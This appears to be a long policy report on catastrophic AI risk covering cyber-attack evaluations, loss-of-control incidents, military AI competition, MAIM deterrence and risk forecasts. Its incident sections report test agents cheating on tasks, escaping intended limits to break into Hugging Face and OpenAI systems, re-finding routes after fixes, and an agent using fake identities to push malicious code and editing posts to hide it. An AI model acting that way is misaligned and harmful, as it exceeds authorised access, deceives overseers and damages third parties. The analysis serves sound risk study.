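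The Last Ones was an easy target because it had about 20 machines, nobody defending it, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger protections, automated security software and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models had broken into the network on every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

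GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's test network took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. However, AISI tested the model with its safeguards switched off, and an attacker would need that version, which the public doesn't have. The network was also small and had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

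Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result is neither proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation nor evidence that a model could evade a capable team of defenders. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That possibility matters more to a planner, because an attacker doesn't need to beat the best-defended target if a hospital or a water company has weaker defences.

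Safeguards hold only while the developer controls access to the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numerical values that make a model work, and anyone can then run a copy and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models with closed ones and found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap persists, a dangerous ability will be available without safeguards about half a year after it first appears, though AISI warns that open models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

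### Attacks on real targets

Simulations measure what a model could do for an attacker rather than what attackers have done with it. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have all recently been targets of separate AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). These attacks, which the article covers in one sentence, show that attackers use AI against governments, but not how much the AI contributed or whether the same people would have succeeded without it.

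Breaking into a company's office network exposes its data but does not by itself cause a catastrophe. A nationwide power cut has the maximum impact score on the British risk register. To cause one, an attacker would probably have to disrupt the control systems of many sites and keep engineers from restarting them. The closest evidence that a model could do part of this comes from AISI's industrial simulation, which had no defenders. The case for planning is therefore that the early parts of such an attack have become much cheaper and faster within a year, while the later parts remain largely untested.

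The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has an unusually full public record. It had no human attacker, so it belongs with the evidence on loss of control.

### Degrees of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies it to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. That arguably meets the European definition, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but it falls well short of the report's definition because people easily regained control.

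Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, deal with this by distinguishing three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

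Loss-of-control events can be rated by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI system and any harmful process it has started. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from a 2011 American risk assessment, which counted a cyber attack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation.

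The threshold is low for this subject, since a large state could absorb a $2 billion loss without much trouble. Many cases of bounded loss of control would therefore be emergencies or disasters in CNAS's terms, well short of catastrophes. Strict loss of control matches CNAS's existential level.

The way Stix and colleagues measure persistence is also flawed. They use economic cost as a proxy for both persistence and the chart's other scale, and give each event the same figure on both. As a result, their chart can't distinguish an expensive failure that ends in an hour from a cheaper one that nobody can stop. Persistence separates loss of control from an ordinary costly accident, and it is what an emergency planner would most want to know.

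Their survey of the literature shows how undeveloped thinking about loss of control was before 2026. It found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, and only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the cost of the outcome. The least expensive of the 12 would cost about $30 billion, and four end in human extinction. Writers had concentrated on very large cases, but the events that actually happened the following July were much smaller.

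### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the fullest account, traces the behaviour back to May. By the end of that month, agents in training had found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to prevent both.

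In July OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills on 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on these 198 tasks started looking for the answers elsewhere and pooled what they found. Some searched for weaknesses, some searched for passwords, and others coordinated the work. From 10 July they used what they had gathered to break into Hugging Face to look for solutions. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data.

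Much of this effort did not help the agents pass the test. Most of them had already cheated to get the answer they needed. They kept going because they believed the test also checked how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

Some agents read the messages and declined to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Others wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. One agent paused over this concern, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as permission.

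After breaking into Hugging Face, the agents gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Security staff found them after an alert on 19 July and the next day linked their activity to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", stopped the test runs, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its largest training runs.

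Much of this account relies on statements from OpenAI, the company that made the mistakes. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review does not cover the signs that the company missed in May and June.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

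At the end of the same month, AISI had an incident of its own. It had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and shut down all the runs within an hour. They have found no resulting harm, but they say it was narrowly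 avoided in several cases.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its remit, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had proper instructions. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and not characters in an exercise.

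A rate of one run in five is not a reason for alarm about ordinary use of the model. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute suspended its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and had resumed most of its work by 1 October. AISI describes its case as one of several across the industry.

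### How much control people lost

Together, the two incidents are good evidence that AI agents will act against real organisations without authorisation when a hard task seems to require it. The activity ended once staff understood what was happening and stopped the runs, so the incidents are not evidence of lasting independence from human control. Both are deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale.

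OpenAI's agents did show some persistence, however. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. They closed one weakness and rebuilt the service the agents had been using. Within days, the agents found new ways to do the same things. A full correction took until the second half of July because the right people were not looking.

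Many security specialists would call this an ordinary security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the signals the company missed, and *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, makes the case in its title. A good deal of evidence supports this view. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards, and its later measurements showed that the set-up of its public products could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also claims that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, though this slightly overstates the monitoring's ability because OpenAI had improved it with this incident in mind.

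OpenAI thinks weak security only partly explains what happened. It found that this kind of cheating had increased during training and that the training had then rewarded it, so the agents already had the tendency when the test began. Stronger security would have limited the damage without removing the tendency, and a more capable model might get past security that would have contained this one.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they wanted freedom from their operators. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner never meant. But an engineering failure like this can still belong in a national plan. A maintenance failure caused the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which killed dozens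 of people.

### What works against people and what works against a hazard

Much of what security services do depends on having a human adversary. They threaten to retaliate, work out who was responsible, and try to learn what an enemy intends before the enemy acts. All of this applies to the misuse of AI. Someone who plans a biological attack may fear prison, buy suspicious materials or confide in a friend. AI may increase the number of such people, but stopping them still takes the same kind of work.

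Generous and colleagues doubted that a threat of retaliation would work on an AI system outside human control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had no territory, money or liberty to lose. A government can still threaten the company that runs the system with fines or liability. This is closer to factory inspection than to nuclear deterrence, because any effect comes from managers taking more care before an accident.

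Attribution still has some value, though now for showing that an intrusion was an accident. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were behind it. If the victim had been a defence ministry during a crisis, officials would have spent those days facing a skilled, well-coordinated intrusion of unknown origin, and might well have suspected a rival state. They would have urgently needed evidence that it was an accident, but that evidence was in a private company's logs, which a foreign government could not have seen.

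Intelligence on intent is even harder to apply to AI agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". No informant could have warned of a plot, because none existed until the agents were already at work. The nearest substitutes are test results and the reasoning that agents write down as they work. Both can be very informative, as OpenAI found when it reviewed the records, but developers hold them, not intelligence services.

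Planners can't treat loss of control like a flood, because an AI system may adapt to countermeasures, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The frequency of past incidents is therefore a poor guide to the next one, as it is with human attackers.

Some preparations would help against both attacks using AI and loss of control. After the December test, Haigh advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix weaknesses within hours, keep tested backups and practise their response to an attack. He admitted that none of this was new. An organisation under attack may not find out for several days whether a criminal is using the model or the model is acting on its own.

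## Military competition as a source of catastrophic AI risk

Defence policy can help cause the disasters it is meant to prevent. A government that fears a rival's AI may cut short the testing of its own, leave its officers less time to check a warning, or field cyber weapons it can't recall. The rival sees some of this and has reason to do the same. A catastrophe could follow even though neither government wanted one.

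### Why both sides race

A government that spends an extra year testing a military system loses little if its rival also waits, but may fall a year behind if the rival doesn't. Usually neither government can find out in advance whether the other will wait, so each tests less to protect its position.

Military competition can trap two states that would both rather be careful, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the state that leads in military AI gains 10 points and the other loses 10. A state that races, by fielding systems without proper tests, adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100 points. Each state therefore loses 5 points on average for every state that races. A state that tests properly adds no risk.

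| | State B tests | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A tests | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −15, B: +5 |
| State A races | A: +5, B: −15 | A: −10, B: −10 |

If B tests, A gains 5 points by racing and nothing by testing. If B races, A loses 10 points by racing and 15 by testing. Racing leaves A 5 points better off either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and lose 10 points each, when they could both have tested and lost nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

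The result depends on the payoffs. A state that races gains 10 points, because it either wins the lead or avoids falling behind, and loses 5 points from the extra risk. If both governments believed that an untested programme added 12 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the loss would exceed the gain and both would test even without a treaty. They would also test if the lead were worth only 4 points. Officials who describe AI as the key to military dominance make the lead seem more valuable, which is one way that treating AI as a security matter can encourage racing.

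Verification can change the result even if neither state changes its mind about the danger. Suppose both states promise to test, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats undetected gains 5 points, while one caught early ends up in a full race and loses 10. With a one in three chance of detection, the average gain from cheating is zero (⅔ × 5 − ⅓ × 10), so any higher chance makes keeping the promise the better choice. Each state still has to expect the other to keep its promise, because racing remains the better choice against a rival that is sure to race.

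Inspectors would find some promises much easier to check than others. They could count AI chips or measure a data centre's power supply, which would show how much computing power a state has. They would find it harder to establish whether the state has tested a system carefully, because the evidence is in internal records that a government could hide or fake.

American policy shows some of the pressure to race. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an AI strategy that promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. In June the White House issued its memorandum on adopting AI across the security agencies. In September President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed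 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A close contest makes racing look more worthwhile to both sides, because saving a little time might decide who leads.

None of these statements proves that either state has put an untested system into service. Armed forces also have reason to test their weapons, since one that fails in battle endangers the forces relying on it. But they test mainly for performance against an enemy. They could easily overlook a rare failure that would harm both sides, because it may never occur in an exercise.

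### False warnings and less time to check them

Escalation is an increase in the intensity of a conflict, for example from boarding a ship to exchanging missiles. AI can contribute to escalation by giving people false information and leaving them less time to discover that it is false.

Suppose a government's system for reading satellite images wrongly reports that a rival is moving its missiles. The government puts its forces on alert as a precaution. The rival detects the alert but doesn't know the reason, so it raises its own readiness, which seems to confirm the original report. If there are a few hours to spare, someone may look at the images and spot the error. But if both sides use AI to plan and order strikes within minutes, each has to worry that pausing to check will let the other act first.

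Military competition over AI is most dangerous where it involves nuclear forces, because a state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike may want to launch them early. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. The system wasn't AI in the modern sense, but with a modern system it would still matter that a person had enough time and independence to doubt its warnings.

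False warnings also multiply when AI makes it easy to search on a large scale. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and an AI tool that reads shipping manifests always flags that ship but also wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000. A search of 10,000 ships would produce one correct warning and about ten false ones. Human analysts might make more mistakes per ship, but they would not have time to read 10,000 manifests.

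### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, according to Hindustan Times' summary of CNN's account. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely, found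 that AI had helped produce the report, and stopped the operation.

All of this comes from anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. Four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two described the preparations to board it. Only one is quoted as saying the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

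Other outlets repeated the story without confirming it independently. The Pentagon told The Daily Beast that it doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and that it remains committed to rigorous verification (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). The news agency Europa Press received a similar reply, according to Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026), which added that Beijing had not yet commented. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate the episode and a strike on Minab in Iran in which a targeting system reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. But the material they released doesn't independently establish either failure, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

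The aborted operation probably happened, given four sources and no denial. It is much less certain how close it came to war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and the affair caused a bitter diplomatic dispute but no fighting. A forced boarding during a regional war would have been more dangerous than that inspection, but it would not necessarily have led to a battle.

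In the Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) claims that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". For that to happen, a boarding would have had to escalate into a battle, and then into a nuclear war that killed everyone. Nothing in the reporting supports the later steps, and RAND's study of extinction scenarios gives reason to doubt that a nuclear war would kill everyone, though it doesn't rule this out. Biddle has a stronger case in complaining that public alarm about runaway AI has drawn attention away from the military's use of AI, since this incident involved a person believing a chatbot's answer, not a chatbot escaping human control.

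The analyst's second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because it made a chatbot's guess look like a finished intelligence product, and readers had no obvious reason to question it. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, one of CNN's sources said such errors were not isolated. Several said young analysts in particular tend to trust the tools too readily, and some senior officials felt AI had put analysts under pressure to work faster. Officials also told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces. A note on the report stating who or what had identified the cargo might have prompted the closer look before any aircraft took off.

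### Cyber agents that spread beyond their targets

Dubber and Lazar use the term "military AI cyber agent" for an AI system that plans and carries out a whole cyber operation by itself. They think researchers have paid too much attention to armed robots compared with these agents. Software can copy itself and needs no fuel or ammunition. A drone or tank that escapes control soon runs out of both, so the result is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe.

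A June 2025 paper found that AI tools could already carry out most stages of a cyber attack with little or no help, from researching the target to hiding inside its network. They still lacked a reliable planner to direct the other tools and choose the attack's final action. The paper describes how a complete agent might work if a government told it to disrupt another country's elections and left every other decision to it. One part of the agent would find the electoral commission's computers and another would work out how to get in. The planner would learn from stolen documents that the commission prints its voter rolls a week before polling day. It would then wipe the records and backups the day before the printing.

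Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent, but the planning problem has become less of an obstacle since they wrote. Models have completed long simulated attacks in tests by the AI Security Institute, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face divided the work among themselves.

States have two reasons to build these weapons and aim them at essential services. Threatening another country's electricity, fuel or water can force its government to make concessions. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand", which retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders or cuts them off. That might appeal to a small state that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect these incentives to push states to field agents as soon as they can, even if they haven't fully tested them.

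A dead hand is especially hard to make safe. To deter anyone, it has to survive an attack on its owner and act without orders, so its designers would want to hide it and spread it across many machines. That would also make it hard for the owner to find and switch off after a false alarm.

Cyber weapons have already spread beyond their targets without AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program, through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and caused about $10 billion in damage. NotPetya used a fixed set of methods, so defenders could study and block them. An AI agent that could look for new weaknesses as defenders fixed the old ones might spread for longer.

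But advanced models need a lot of computing power, which limits how they could spread. An agent that broke into a hospital's office computers probably couldn't run a full copy of itself there. It would have to stay in contact with a model running elsewhere, and defenders could cut that link. Smaller models can run in more places but cope less well with surprises. The danger will therefore depend heavily on how capable small models become. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping such agents away from rogue groups, researching ways to disable one that has escaped, and investing in infrastructure that can work without computers.

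### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states could restrain one another by threatening sabotage. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a data company.

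*Superintelligence Strategy* first considers what might happen if one state got far ahead in building superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If that state lost control of its system, every other state would be in danger. If it kept control, it might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. AI might help it find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down the rival's missiles, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. Other states would have reason to stop the project in either case.

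Each state would therefore threaten to disable any rival's project aimed at dominance. It might secretly interfere with a model's training, attack the data centre's computers, or bomb the building. For the threat to work, the state would need to know where the project was, what it was doing and roughly how close it was to success.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to be stable because sabotaging an AI system is fairly easy compared with building one. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project has little to gain from starting it. In the payoff table, the threat removes the 10-point lead that makes racing worthwhile. They believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but they call it only "potentially stable". To maintain it, they suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, put AI infrastructure far from cities, and let others see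 some of what happens inside their data centres.

#### Detection

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. The same building might run office software one month and train a military model the next. A better training method could also advance a project without new construction. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing on its own machines in the summer of 2026. A foreign intelligence service would usually know much less, so it might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

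#### Red lines

There is no agreed definition of a bid for dominance. A clear line might be the moment when AI systems take over AI research, but a company can hand over that work gradually. Each step looks too small to justify an attack, so the threatened state keeps waiting while its rival advances. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty, listing setting thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among their "wicked problems", open-ended problems where an attempted solution often creates new ones.

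#### Escalation

A threat of sabotage deters only if the rival believes it. In the payoff table, a state that tests while its rival races loses 15 points. Suppose it could erase that loss through sabotage, but at the risk of a war in which it would lose 100 points. Sabotage would be worth it only if the chance of war were below 15%. A rival that believed the risk was higher could dismiss the threat and keep racing. But if sabotage seemed nearly free of risk, states might use it often and on weak evidence.

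#### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden act | A nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake once it happens | A bid for AI dominance, which has no agreed definition |
| Warning | Satellites and radar can detect missile launches, with occasional false alarms | States need inside knowledge of what a project is doing |
| Timing of the response | Mainly after an attack | Before the rival succeeds, on an estimate of what it might do |
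| Effect of the response | Surviving weapons can destroy the attacker's cities | Sabotage may only delay the project, and copies of the model may survive |
| Cost of a mistake | Possibly both countries | A wrecked data centre, and perhaps a war |

MAIM does better on the last condition. A government might well sabotage a data centre when it would never start a nuclear war, so the threat is more believable, and both countries would probably survive a mistake. MAIM is weaker on the other four conditions. Iran's nuclear programme shows the limits of sabotage. The Stuxnet program, widely thought to be American and Israeli, wrecked about a thousand uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching.

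Timing is MAIM's most serious weakness. Nuclear deterrence has lasted partly because a government can absorb an attack and still retaliate, so it doesn't have to act on the first warning. Under MAIM, a government that waits for proof may act too late, so it would have to attack based on intelligence reports. The story of the Chinese ship suggests how unreliable those could be, especially if AI had helped to write them. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to integrate AI carefully into military command, which could leave less time to check such reports.

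"Superintelligence Strategy" is probably right that states would consider sabotage if they believed a rival was about to gain lasting dominance. But fear of sabotage could lead a state to hide its project or move it underground, leaving its rival with worse intelligence about it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be more stable if states agreed on limits and could verify them, but that would require much of the cooperation that a treaty needs.

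### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar take public statements by nuclear-armed states as a sign that all of them want to keep AI out of launch decisions. The Lima statement addressed the worst case, but it included no means of verification and did not cover the use of AI in producing the warnings that leaders act on. A president with full control over a nuclear launch could still order one because an AI system had misread a radar signal.

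Presidents Trump and Xi went further when they met at the White House in September 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

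The channel needs rules about when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they share it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident involving nuclear command systems.

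A working channel could help most with runaway cyber agents. A government whose agent had escaped could warn the other side before it mistook the intrusion for an attack. But the government giving the warning would have to admit to having the weapon, and perhaps explain how it worked. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The channel would probably have been little use in a case like the Chinese ship, because officials thought they were reading ordinary intelligence until shortly before the operation and so had no AI incident to report.

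The agreement does even less about racing. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times. Shared methods could make testing quicker and cheaper, but neither government would know from the exchange whether the other was using them. McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

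Bessent said that Trump and Xi would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where they were due to meet around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Five days before the summit, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent had not said whether the incident channel was working yet.

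## How AI compares with nuclear war, pandemics and natural catastrophes

A government that plans for rare disasters has to decide how much effort to devote to AI relative to other threats. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war and rapid climate change. RAND produced the report for the US Department of Homeland Security, which needed it to comply with a 2022 law.

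Natural hazards are the easiest to quantify. A supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, happens about once in 15,000 years, so the chance in any one century is about 0.7%. An asteroid 300 metres wide could devastate a country and hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years. One ten times as wide would do global damage but hits only once in ten million years. Scientists can check these figures against the geological record, although the record of eruptions has gaps.

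Risks that depend on people were much harder to estimate. Forecasts of the chance of a nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to over 80%. The evidence that natural pandemics will become more common was strong, but there was little evidence about laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens. Willis and colleagues put the chance of global warming above 4°C at less than 1%. They gave no figure for AI, calling the likelihood "deeply uncertain" because it depends on what people decide to do with the technology. They also found little data or rigorous modelling to base an estimate on.

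They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall over the following decade. The other four risks seemed to be growing, though for AI they couldn't say by how much.

### What has changed since RAND's assessment

There is now much more evidence about AI than RAND had in 2024. Hong and colleagues have tested whether models help novices in a laboratory, the AI Security Institute has measured how well models attack networks, and OpenAI has published a detailed account of agents breaking into another company. This evidence shows what models can do and how they behave, but not how often a catastrophe would follow, so RAND's judgement about likelihood still stands.

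RAND's 2024 judgement about emergency response to an AI disaster no longer holds. Willis and colleagues listed ways to respond to and recover from each of the other disasters, such as food stockpiles for nuclear war and evacuation for an eruption. For AI they wrote "not applicable", because nobody knew what form an AI disaster would take. A year later, RAND published a framework by Somani and colleagues for loss-of-control emergencies.

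Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses from those in which they never could. A response plan is useful only for incidents that people can still stop. For the rest, he recommends hardening infrastructure in advance so that people can always regain control, for instance by giving them a physical way to shut down power stations quickly. Nobody has tried these measures in a real catastrophe, but they are specific enough for officials to test.

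RAND advised governments to fund research on poorly understood catastrophes and to write plans once the evidence was adequate. By that standard, AI was mainly a subject for research in 2024. The evidence is now good enough to plan for cyber attacks and small losses of control, but not for the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which RAND also listed as a possible consequence of AI.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

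When there is no record of past events to count, researchers can ask people for estimates instead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics.

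Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them after discussions in groups of their own kind and finally in mixed groups. They answered 59 questions, and most spent dozens of hours on the task, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper that draws on the results. The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, so they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest.

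The organisers hoped that good arguments would bring the two groups together. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. They differed most over long-run risks from AI.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people. These are the median forecasts for AI, from an analysis that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, and for nuclear weapons, from the Forecasting Research Institute:

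| Cause of catastrophe and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

The main tournament excluded disease because the funders worried that discussing it might give someone dangerous ideas. In a single survey afterwards, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen by 2100 and a 0.8% chance of one from an engineered pathogen. Hadshar gives no expert medians for either type of pathogen.

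### Whether AI or nuclear war ranks first

In 2022 forecasts for the period to 2100, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, while experts thought an AI catastrophe was 50% more likely than a nuclear one. For the period to 2030, both groups thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely, superforecasters by a factor of 50 and experts by a factor of about three. Based on these forecasts, a defence ministry with a five-year budget could rank nuclear war first whichever group it trusted.

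The experts' ranking has limits. It compares 30 AI specialists' view of AI with 13 nuclear specialists' view of nuclear weapons, and people who worry about a danger may be more likely to specialize in it. The five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave AI only a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. This is well below the 8% that nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

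The risks rank differently for extinction. Superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, and a 0.074% chance that nuclear weapons would. The experts' figures were 3% and 0.55%. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to end humanity. Superforecasters expected roughly one AI catastrophe in six to kill nearly everyone, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54.

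All of these forecasts were made before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to be settled and shows that participants underestimated the speed of AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

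The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, and forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no relation to their views of the long-run risk. The short-run results therefore don't show that the experts are right about catastrophe. A forecaster who underestimates how soon AI will solve hard mathematics could still be right that it won't kill 800 million people.

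Some participants gave low forecasts because they doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to do such harm. Faster progress weakens that reason. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, their median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. If progress since 2022 has made such AI more likely by 2070, the superforecasters' own reasoning implies a higher risk than they gave that year.

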